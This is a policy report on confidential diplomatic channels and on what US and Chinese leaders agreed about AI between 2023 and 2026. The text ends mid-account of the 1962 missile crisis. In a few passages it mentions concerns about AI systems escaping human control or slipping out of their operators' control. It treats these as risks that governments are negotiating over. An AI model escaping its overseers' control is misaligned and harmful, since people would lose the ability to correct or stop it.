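# Confidential channels between leaders and international agreements on AI risk

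## What is a confidential channel between leaders?

A confidential channel between leaders is a way for two heads of government to deal with each other, in person or through people they trust, without telling the public. Governments have used such channels to explore ceasefires, arms limits and diplomatic recognition of enemies. A well-known channel ran between Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to US President Richard Nixon, and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, while the State Department and the Soviet foreign ministry held their own negotiations.

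By late 2026, whether such a channel could produce lasting commitments on advanced AI, above all between the United States and China, had become a practical question. In September, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a line for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that experts worry about people using AI for hacking or to develop biological weapons, and about AI systems escaping human control. The two governments weigh these dangers differently, and Beijing has been more concerned with the stability of its regime and making its own hardware.

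### Back channels and their neighbours

*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines back channels as "officially sanctioned negotiations conducted in secret between the parties to a dispute". They run alongside the acknowledged talks or replace them. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) uses a broader definition that includes any secret communication between the leaderships of opposing groups that aims at a settlement, even hints and exploratory contacts long before anyone negotiates. The narrower definition is more useful here because a commitment has to come from someone with the authority to make it.

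The front channel is the negotiation that both governments acknowledge, usually conducted by diplomats and technical experts. The public seldom sees inside it either. According to Pruitt, ordinary closed-door diplomacy differs from a back channel only in that people know it is going on. Sa'eb Eraqat, a Palestinian negotiator who worked in both, called closed-door talks "off-media" negotiations and approved of them because "the pressure of the media kills the negotiations". He liked real back channels much less, and complained to Wanis-St. John that the Israelis would negotiate in secret with one of his colleagues whenever they disliked what they had heard from him. The chapter *Quiet and Secret Diplomacy* draws roughly the same line, between simple discretion and a conscious wish to keep the activity out of view.

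Track II talks bring together academics, retired officials and other experts who cannot commit their governments. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) adopts the diplomat Joseph Montville's definition of Track II as unofficial contact that helps leaders by exploring possible solutions without formal bargaining. After direct US–Chinese military talks broke off in 2022, the White House used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming them and then took those ideas into formal negotiations, as Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR. Some people take part in both Track II and official talks. Puneet Talwar, a White House official, attended Track II meetings on Iran's nuclear programme and later joined the secret official talks.

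A Track II meeting becomes a back channel when the participants acquire a mandate. This happened partway through the 1993 talks near Oslo between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). PLO officials attended all twelve rounds, but for the first five Israel sent two university professors who kept in close touch with members of the government. Israeli officials took over for the last seven. Pruitt counts the whole series as back-channel communication, but under Wanis-St. John's definition the early rounds arguably look more like secret Track II.

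Hotlines are another kind of channel, and they are mostly public. In June 1963 the American and Soviet delegates Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on a direct link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. Each government had to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own head of government. Encoding equipment at both ends kept the messages private, but the agreement was public, and Kennedy (1963) said the same day that the link was meant to help reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The AI incident channel of September 2026 is the same kind of channel. Such lines are meant to carry warnings, though leaders could also use them to bargain.

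### Four things that can be secret

The philosopher Sissela Bok, quoted in Wanis-St. John's *Back Channel Negotiation* (2016), defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching a particular person. So it always makes sense to ask who the secret is kept from and what exactly the insiders are hiding. Kissinger, for example, hid initiatives towards the Soviet Union from the US secretary of state, while the Soviets knew all about them.

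Suppose the United States and China agree that for six months neither country will train an AI model using more than a fixed amount of compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres). Each will give the other electricity records from its largest data centres as proof. The deal is the same in all four cases below.

- The governments hide the talks. Envoys meet for four months in a Singapore hotel, under cover of a trade visit, and nobody admits it. Then the two leaders publish the full text. Oslo went like this, ending in a signing ceremony in Washington.
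- They hide what the negotiators say. Both capitals announce the talks and the dates, and afterwards report only that the exchange was candid. Outsiders learn about the limit when the text comes out. A great deal of ordinary diplomacy works this way.
- They hide the terms. Each government's readout, its own published summary of the leaders' meeting, contains a line about AI safety. The limit itself sits in an unpublished letter, or only in the memories of the people who were in the room. This is a private understanding: a commitment between leaders whose terms nobody publishes.
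- They hide the evidence of compliance. Everyone can read the limit, but the electricity records go only to the two governments. Companies, voters and third countries have to take their word for it.

Governments can combine these as they like, and a private understanding may involve all four. The most important distinction for this report is between secret talks with public terms, where the secrecy ends once there is a text, and secret terms, which stay hidden after the agreement takes effect. The Israeli scholar Aharon Klieman, who wrote one of the first books on the subject, found that back channels lead to public agreements, wholly secret accords, and public agreements with secret side-deals. Leaders who publish an agreement may therefore have also made promises that the text leaves out.

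### Who carries the talks

Leaders sometimes hold the confidential talks themselves, but more often a national security adviser, or a private person with unusual access to the president or prime minister, does it for them. Because leaders sometimes talk directly, some writers have treated summits as back channels. Wanis-St. John objects that the two are easy to tell apart, since a summit can be secret but most are far from it.

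Access to the leader gives an envoy more freedom to negotiate. A career diplomat in a front channel works from instructions, while somebody who speaks to the leader every day can say what the leader would really accept, depart from declared policy, and tentatively agree to something on the spot. Nixon was closer to Kissinger than to his secretary of state, William Rogers, and gave Kissinger more freedom in talks with the Soviets, the Chinese and the North Vietnamese. Wanis-St. John found that from 1993 to 2000 every Israeli and Palestinian back-channel negotiator was closer to the top leadership than the front-channel negotiators were, and had more freedom.

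A leader may authorise a channel only after it has opened, or never. South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, opened discreet contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in 1985 and only afterwards told President P. W. Botha, who authorised the talks and insisted that they be kept from other ministers at first. Between September 1994 and October 1995, the Israeli politician Yossi Beilin and the PLO's Mahmoud Abbas led secret talks in Stockholm that produced a draft framework for a permanent peace. By Beilin's account, he kept the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, informed but did not tell the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. An Israeli opponent of the peace process assassinated Rabin in November 1995, and neither side then thought it feasible even to reveal the draft.

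When leaders cannot risk direct contact, intermediaries carry their messages. In Northern Ireland, Gerry Adams, leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Provisional IRA, talked to the moderate nationalist John Hume. Hume talked to officials of the Irish Republic, and they talked to the British. None of these conversations looked remarkable, so nobody noticed that messages were passing between Adams and the British. Pruitt says that messages can be distorted this way, since any intermediary may mishear or hope too much. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to check whether the PLO's negotiator there really spoke for its chairman, Yasser Arafat. AI would add a further difficulty, because a deal might depend on how to count computing power, and a leader's confidant may know very little about that.

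### What leaders might promise on AI

The candidates run, roughly, from the easiest to agree on to the hardest.

1. Notify each other of incidents, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer control or an AI-driven cyberattack that spreads across borders. This costs little, and each side wants the other's warnings. Economic officials from both countries had already discussed early warnings in New York before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.
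2. Keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and other major military decisions. For the nuclear part there is a precedent, a statement by President Joe Biden and Xi in 2024.
3. Withhold dangerous capabilities from non-state actors such as terrorist groups and criminal hackers. Now each government has to control what its own companies release, including models that anyone can download.
4. Limit or pause the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. This asks both countries to give up ground in a race they each think important. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow down, the idea went over badly in China, NPR reported.

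The order reflects how much each promise would require a country to give up, and is a poor guide to how easy the promise would be to check. A rule about who makes decisions inside a military command could well be harder to check than a limit on very large data centres.

### Why a wish to agree is not enough

Rivals can sincerely want an agreement and still break it. No court or police force can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each has to consider what happens if it keeps its word and the other does not. Political scientists often model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In a version of the training pause with invented numbers, each country scores 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3 if the other pauses, 1 against 0 if the other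 races). As a result, two governments that would both prefer a joint pause to a race can still end up racing.

The standard solution, which Wanis-St. John traces through the work of Robert Keohane and others, is repetition. If the two countries face the same choice every year and one breach ends the cooperation for good, a cheater gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year. A country that keeps the deal gets 3 each year, so after two years it has 6 to the cheater's 5, and the gap keeps growing. This gives it a reason to keep the agreement even without goodwill. But the reasoning holds only if the other side would notice a breach and the country considering one cares about later years. A government might not care about them if it believed a few months' lead in AI would settle the contest for good.

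Another reason can come from domestic politics. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. The idea goes back to Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, who modelled crises in which backing down does a leader more damage the further the public confrontation has gone. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments and found such costs across a wide range of conditions. Both papers concern threats, but later survey experiments found that a president also loses support by promising to stay out of a conflict and then entering it, which is closer to the restraint an AI agreement would require. In both cases, voters can punish a leader for breaking a commitment only if they know about it.

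Some people will also want the agreement to fail. Wanis-St. John calls them spoilers, meaning people or groups with a stake in the matter, often not in the negotiations, who try to stop the parties from reaching an agreement or carrying it out. For AI, they might be legislators, ministries, or companies whose plans a training limit would disrupt.

### What "durable" means

An agreement is durable if it survives a dispute, a leak and a change of leader.

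The dispute may be unrelated to the agreement, such as a quarrel over chip exports. In December 1992 Israel deported 415 Hamas activists, and the Palestinian delegation walked out of the public talks in Washington until April 1993. The secret Oslo channel opened in January, during the walkout, and continued without a break. This example shows that a secret conversation can survive a dispute, but it is harder for a commitment to survive one.

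A leak can force a confidential channel to close. From 1990 to 1993, the British government communicated through an intermediary with Martin McGuinness, Adams's lieutenant. The channel had to close after a journalist discovered and reported it. Pruitt thinks the peace process continued because other channels were open at the same time.

A change of leader may be the hardest thing for an agreement to survive, even a public one. Israel and the PLO signed their Interim Agreement, which ran to some four hundred pages with annexes and maps, in September 1995. Binyamin Netanyahu won the Israeli election the following May and, in Wanis-St. John's account, spent his whole term suspending and renegotiating the agreement's troop withdrawals. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, seems to have had a similar worry after the September 2026 summit. Wang told the Associated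 Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the relationship between Trump and Xi was important, but that the new working-level and military contacts looked like an attempt to make the stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized".

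## What have American and Chinese leaders agreed on AI, and how much of it is public?

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at at least five meetings between November 2023 and November 2026, and their officials held separate talks on it in Geneva and New York. The results are modest: an agreement to keep talking, a plan for a line to handle AI incidents, and a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added a promise about military decisions more generally. Each government publishes its own account of these meetings, or sometimes none, so finding out what both accept requires comparing the accounts.

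| Meeting | Outcome | Public text | Do both sides confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Official talks on AI | Separate accounts | Yes, and both came to the talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | First talks, no agreement | Separate readouts | Yes |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | One sentence | The White House announced it, and Chinese scholars treat it as agreed |
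| Beijing, May 2026 | A new official dialogue | A Chinese spokesman's statement, American interviews | Yes, but only Bessent described its purpose |
| New York, September 2026 | US proposal for notifying each other of incidents | None | Both confirm the talks; the proposal is known from Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, plus an incident channel | Two nearly identical texts | Yes |
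| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | None, only a television interview | No, only the American side |

In all of these cases, neither government announced a way to check that the other was keeping its word. Often there was little to check, since anyone can see whether two governments hold talks. The lack of a check matters for the two promises about weapons.

### From Woodside to Lima

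President Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. On AI, they agreed only that their governments should hold official talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats this as the start of formal communication between the two countries about AI. Delegations met for these talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares what the two governments published afterwards. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both sounded willing to continue. The Americans also publicly objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese to American export controls on AI chips.

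One explanation for the poor result is that the governments sent the wrong people. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Scott Singer is a well-informed outsider who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and convenes Track II talks between AI experts from the two countries. Geopolitechs describes a broader Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania and supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and two other agencies. In this account, Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject that could help steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted to manage a particular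 danger.

Geopolitechs also judges the outcome less harshly, describing Geneva as a meeting for "setting up the table". The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* goes further and credits Geneva with producing the agreement that Biden and Xi reached six months later at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. If that is right, the talks were less of a failure than Singer suggests, but the newsletter does not explain how they led to the agreement.

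According to the White House, the two sides affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs counts this as the first time the two countries' leaders had said so. Chinese scholars have since treated it as common ground. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and wants the United States and China to agree on red lines instead.

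Sun's proposal suggests that the Lima sentence leaves a lot open. Suppose an AI system detects a missile launch, judges whether it is real, and ranks the possible responses, and a president then has six minutes to choose one. A human makes the decision, but bases it almost entirely on what the system provided. Two governments could both keep the Lima commitment while building very different systems, and neither would be able to find out what the other had built.

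The official talks on AI risk stopped after Lima. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for more than a year the two governments negotiated mainly about chips and computing power.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Guo gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

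Washington was slower to put anything official in writing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, set out the leaders' wish for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced the AI dialogue when Guo spoke two days later. The public knew of the American position only from television, where Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices, meant to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, which Beijing did not confirm. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had seemed to have something broader in mind when he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of the need to "check brakes before setting off".

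Asked on Fox News about guardrails, Trump said it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other", but a moment later he added that "we want to have some guardrails".

Both governments confirmed that there would be a dialogue, but only Bessent had explained its purpose. Guo's statement confirmed that the dialogue would happen but not its purpose or timetable, although The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* presents it as a confirmation of Bessent's earlier remarks. The talks began in September, about four months after the summit.

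### Two texts from Washington

Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks in Geneva in 2024. Diplomats and national security officials ran the 2024 talks, but the officials who negotiate tariffs were now in charge of the subject.

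The White House published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published the Chinese version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American lines on AI in full, so the two versions can be compared directly.

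| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term SI | Yes | Not on the list |

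"Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". Other writers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but nothing in either text suggests that the two leaders limited their agreement to such systems.

The texts match on substance, which makes the dialogue and the channel the best-documented AI commitments the two leaders have made. They fit the pattern of closed-door talks followed by public terms, but the terms lack detail. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The Chinese list includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts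 quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing.

One government's account of what the other accepted is weak evidence, even when nobody is lying. The White House said both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of eight results does not mention this, and Xinhua kept writing "AI". Perhaps Xi nodded politely and his officials ignored the term, or perhaps the Americans mistook politeness for agreement. Either way, someone who read only the American fact sheet would have believed that Beijing had adopted a term it does not use. This happened even though no security interest was at stake and neither side had much reason to mislead.

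There is also some doubt about what the November exchange was meant to be. Yonhap took the American wording to refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the second round of the new dialogue may have been one of many items in the presidents' conversation, with no separate session of experts.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the year's Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they spoke for about an hour. In the Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions.

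In the readout, Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It did not use that phrase for AI, and the lines on AI appear as Xi's own view of what the countries should do.

Trump did not formally take questions in China, though reporters usually expect a president to do so abroad (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*). The news about military AI came a day later, when Bessent returned home and told CNBC that the agreement was one of the trip's main achievements. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the commitment in three ways that do not mean the same thing. The differences could matter for a swarm of drones whose software picks its own targets during a battle that a general has ordered.

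- Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Under this rule the drones would need a human for each choice of target.
- In the same sentence he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Now everything depends on whether an attack by the swarm counts as major.
- Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The swarm would be acceptable, because a human launched the operation.

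"Involved" is also a weaker requirement than "control", the word the two countries used about nuclear weapons in 2024. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve a strike plan that a machine wrote is involved in the decision but may not control it.

Beijing's readout does not confirm Bessent's account, and the Reuters story relies on him alone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the commitment would work. Xi's phrase about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it does not confirm a new commitment, because Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House in September, when nobody had announced a military commitment.

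Bessent is unlikely to have invented the exchange. Beijing confirmed the outline of his television account of the May summit within days, and he was travelling with the president and had led the earlier talks. A more likely problem is that Xi agreed with a general sentiment and Bessent turned it into a rule, or that Xi accepted a rule that was narrower or wider than any of Bessent's versions. On the public record, the Shenzhen commitment is one side's report of a conversation. An official disclosed the gist of this private understanding, but nobody published its terms.

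The evidence for an agreement on "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. The phrase appears in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a page from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, which attributes it to an NBC interview with Trump. Trump is a primary source for what he thinks he agreed to, but in the quoted passage he says only that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and then admits that "we didn't get into the definition". He is describing a shared opinion rather than the agreement reported in the headline.

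Even the exact words "minimum guardrails" are doubtful. BigGo Finance quotes Trump as praising China's "limitless demand" for farm goods and calling a relationship "very unbalanced". Ng, who covered the summit for The Straits Times, quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite" and "very lopsided". BigGo Finance also converts its dollar figures into yen. The simplest explanation is that its quotations were translated into Japanese and back, in which case Trump may have said something close to "minimum guardrails" without using that phrase. The Chinese readout contains nothing like it.

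### Trump in public and his officials at the table

While these talks went on, Trump kept saying publicly that he did not want limits on AI. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control it. Two days later, on the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China's position was the same and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control.

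Trump agreed to set up a dialogue, but within a week of the fact sheet he had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the same time, he announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies. In Shenzhen, he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

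His Treasury secretary, meanwhile, was proposing a notification system to a Chinese vice premier. Roytburg concluded in September that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy "don't fully line up". The diplomacy was private only in that the talks were closed. The meetings between Bessent and Vice Premier He were publicly known, and Bessent himself described the proposal, so this was a front channel in the terms set out earlier. No public evidence shows that the two leaders have a back channel on AI.

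Part of the contradiction also disappears because a president can support a telephone line between two capitals and still reject regulation. The line puts no limit on any American company and creates no international authority. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, tried to make this distinction after the September summit. In a post quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, he wrote that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue", but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The telephone line is harder to reconcile with Trump's remarks of early October, which concerned cooperation with China on safety, the subject he had just agreed to discuss.

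Trump's tough talk may be cover for a deal. Because he has told the United Nations that he will never accept foreign control of AI, few of his supporters will suspect him of weakness if he signs a modest agreement with Beijing. He may also get better terms if the Chinese think he would be happy with no deal. Beijing has a public position to protect too. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had called fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership had dismissed an American executive's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments then agreed to a dialogue about risks.

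The commitment may instead be weak. A leader who never defends an agreement in public risks little backlash by dropping it. Officials have less reason to work on a channel if the president doesn't seem to care about it. Chinese negotiators can also read Trump's posts, and may decide not to make major concessions in return.

So far the evidence favours the second reading. Everything that both governments confirmed in 2026 is about holding talks, and the only promise about conduct comes from one side and exists in three versions. If the public rejection were cover for serious bargaining, one would expect a more demanding text to appear eventually. None had by early December, but that was only about ten weeks after the Washington summit, a short time for a negotiation of this kind. A published definition of an "incident", a first notification sent through the channel, or a statement from Beijing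 about military decisions would be some evidence of serious bargaining.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." He presumably meant this as reassurance, but it describes an arrangement that lasts only while both men are in power.

### What outsiders cannot know

The public record does not show whether Xi accepted the rule that Bessent described, which version he accepted if he did, or whether anyone wrote it down. The two leaders may have made other promises about AI that neither government has mentioned, for instance on the training of powerful models, but there is no public evidence that they did.

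The lack of detail is poor evidence for or against a secret agreement. The two leaders would keep quiet about one, and they would have nothing to publish if they had agreed on nothing more than a friendly sentence. The line missing from the Chinese readout is similarly ambiguous. Xi may never have made the promise, or Beijing may have preferred not to advertise it while Washington was tightening its chip restrictions.

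Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects trade to take up much of the agenda, with tariff cuts to finish and a truce that runs out on 10 January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". If the promise about military decisions is shared, Beijing could easily include it in its own readout of the Miami meeting.

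## Why can rivals agree in secret on what they cannot agree in public?

When a leader negotiates in public, critics allege weakness and opponents start organising before the leader knows whether the other side wants a deal. Wanis-St. John identifies four unknowns, which are what a leader will lose by entering talks, what spoilers will do, what the other side really wants, and how the talks will end. He argues that any one of them can push leaders into a back channel.

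### Four uncertainties

Talks are hard to start when agreeing to meet already counts as a concession. Governments demand a ceasefire or disarmament first, or deny that the other side has any right to negotiate. Israel outlawed contact with the PLO for years, yet Israeli officials held their first secret meetings with PLO officials in 1985. Because neither side acknowledged the meetings, neither had to concede anything to start talking.

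The United States and China recognise each other and hold announced talks on AI, so they have little of this problem until someone proposes a limit on AI itself. If Trump's officials openly asked Beijing about a joint cap on training, he would be giving up his public opposition to international control before knowing whether Beijing was interested. Beijing would also have to explain why it was discussing a cap after complaining of fearmongering.

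Spoilers cannot organise against talks they have not heard of. By the time they find out, the parties may have signed an agreement, which is harder to stop than a proposal. Wanis-St. John adds that negotiators sometimes strengthen their own spoilers on purpose, to show that they cannot make concessions. In 2004 the Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, urged voters to reject a UN plan for reunifying Cyprus. An American president could likewise encourage Congress to denounce any limit on AI training and then tell Beijing that Congress would never allow one. This tactic is less useful when Congress does not know about the talks.

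The third uncertainty is what the other side really wants. Negotiators open by asking for more than they need, so their counterparts cannot tell which demands are firm. In a back channel, an envoy can try out an idea without committing to it. A leader can also float one proposal in the open talks and a different one in secret, and compare the replies. On AI, secrecy would probably help most with this uncertainty. Each government would like to know whether the other would slow down if it believed its rival would too, but each has reasons to say no in public. An envoy could ask privately and get a conditional yes, though that answer might be a bluff meant to make the other side hesitate, and secrecy would not help expose it.

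Leaders also dislike being associated with failure. The Camp David summit of July 2000 between Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed after its American mediators had been too confident, setting off a political crisis for the Israeli government. When a secret envoy comes home with nothing, nobody is embarrassed. For AI, this matters mainly when leaders themselves negotiate. The Geneva talks of 2024 ended without an agreement and did little visible harm to either government, but failure would be more damaging at a summit that Trump and Xi had announced as a negotiation on frontier models.

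### The audience at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game on two levels. At Level I, negotiators look for a deal with each other. At Level II, each has to get the deal accepted at home. Putnam calls this second step ratification, which includes any decision needed to endorse or carry out the deal, with or without a vote. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. Chinese ministries and generals could play a similar role.

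A side's win-set is the set of deals that people at home would accept. An agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. Suppose the dispute is over how many times a year each country may inspect the other's largest data centres. Enough people in Washington would support a deal with at least four inspections, and enough people in Beijing would support one with at most six, so four, five or six would pass in both capitals. Then the talks become front-page news, and Americans who had paid no attention, and who would lose little if the talks collapsed, insist on at least eight, so no number would pass in both capitals.

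Putnam thinks diplomats value secrecy partly because publicity often draws in people who are less worried about having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. Publicity seems to have reduced both sides' flexibility in the Panama Canal negotiations, and talks between the United States and Iran on trading arms for hostages collapsed as soon as they became public.

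However, if a deal needs the consent of people who were left out of the talks, secrecy only delays the point at which they can reject it. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, or ordinary cheating, from involuntary defection, where a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it ratified. The Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato made Nixon a promise on textiles that he could not keep. A president who privately promised Xi a limit on AI training, and then needed legislation to impose it on American companies, could end up in the same position. Secrecy also weakens a good bargaining argument. American negotiators told Panama that any canal treaty had to satisfy sixty-seven senators, which they could hardly have said about a deal they meant to hide from the Senate.

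Leaders may also have reason to let the public see some of the pressure. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus that other governments wanted. He posed as reluctant throughout, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favoured it. Foreign pressure helped him overcome opposition at home. Some American AI companies have asked for a global agreement to slow down. A president who privately agreed with them might therefore want Beijing to push for one, but this would work only if the public could see Beijing pushing.

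Even without hawks in the room, an audience changes how negotiators behave. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that negotiators tend to posture instead of compromising when their constituents can watch them. It supports this with evidence from eighteenth-century disputes about opening parliaments to the public and from a more recent one about the European Union's Council of Ministers. Fingleton and Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, constituents do not know how well their negotiator can read the other side, and behind closed doors they see only the result. If they can watch the bargaining, a poor negotiator bargains more aggressively to look like a good one, which makes delay or breakdown more likely.

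Because of that last detail, the model supports keeping observers out of the room during the bargaining, but not hiding the terms afterwards. American and Chinese officials already discuss AI behind closed doors, and much of the posturing happens in public, in speeches and social media posts.

Pruitt quotes Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the Oslo talks, as saying that the Israelis and Palestinians in the official Washington talks appeared to spend almost all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90 per cent of their waking hours really negotiating. These are Egeland's impressions, and he had reason to be proud of Oslo. Pruitt also gives explanations other than the absence of an audience: fewer people took part, the meetings were informal, and a tentative offer in a back channel is usually not binding.

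### Keeping a secret together

Secrecy may also change the relationship between the negotiators. *Together in the middle* (Ó Dochartaigh, 2011) draws on the private papers of the intermediary Brendan Duddy to study a channel that connected the IRA and the British government over twenty years. Ó Dochartaigh found that the two sides became more predictable to each other and developed some trust, though he calls it extremely limited. He also found that negotiators began to argue within their own organisations for changes in position.

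Ó Dochartaigh gives two reasons. Both sides had to work together to keep the channel secret, which built trust even when the negotiation was stuck. The channel also existed to get around opponents on both sides, so each side had an interest in helping the other manage its own opponents.

The channel he describes had a short chain of people, involved the principals directly and relied on one main line of communication. Pruitt recommends several lines, so that leaders can check messages and stay in touch if one fails, but it is hard to combine that with so small a channel. Checking mattered here because Duddy did more than carry messages. According to The Irish Times' *Fake it till you make it*, he initiated the contact and worked to bring the two positions closer together.

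Personal trust did not guarantee a result either. The Conversation reports that the IRA offered a ceasefire through the channel in early 1993, but the British government did not agree to talks in response. By this account, the channel had already fallen into disuse when the *Observer* exposed it that November, whereas Pruitt writes that the exposure shut it down. The exposure then helped speed up a settlement. Washington and Beijing would find continuity difficult, since many American officials leave with the president who appointed them.

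### The missile trade of October 1962

On Saturday 27 October 1962, the Soviet Union was finishing nuclear missile bases in Cuba, the US Navy was blockading the island, and a missile had just shot down an American spy plane, killing its pilot. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had implied in a letter on Friday that he would withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter on Saturday, he also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

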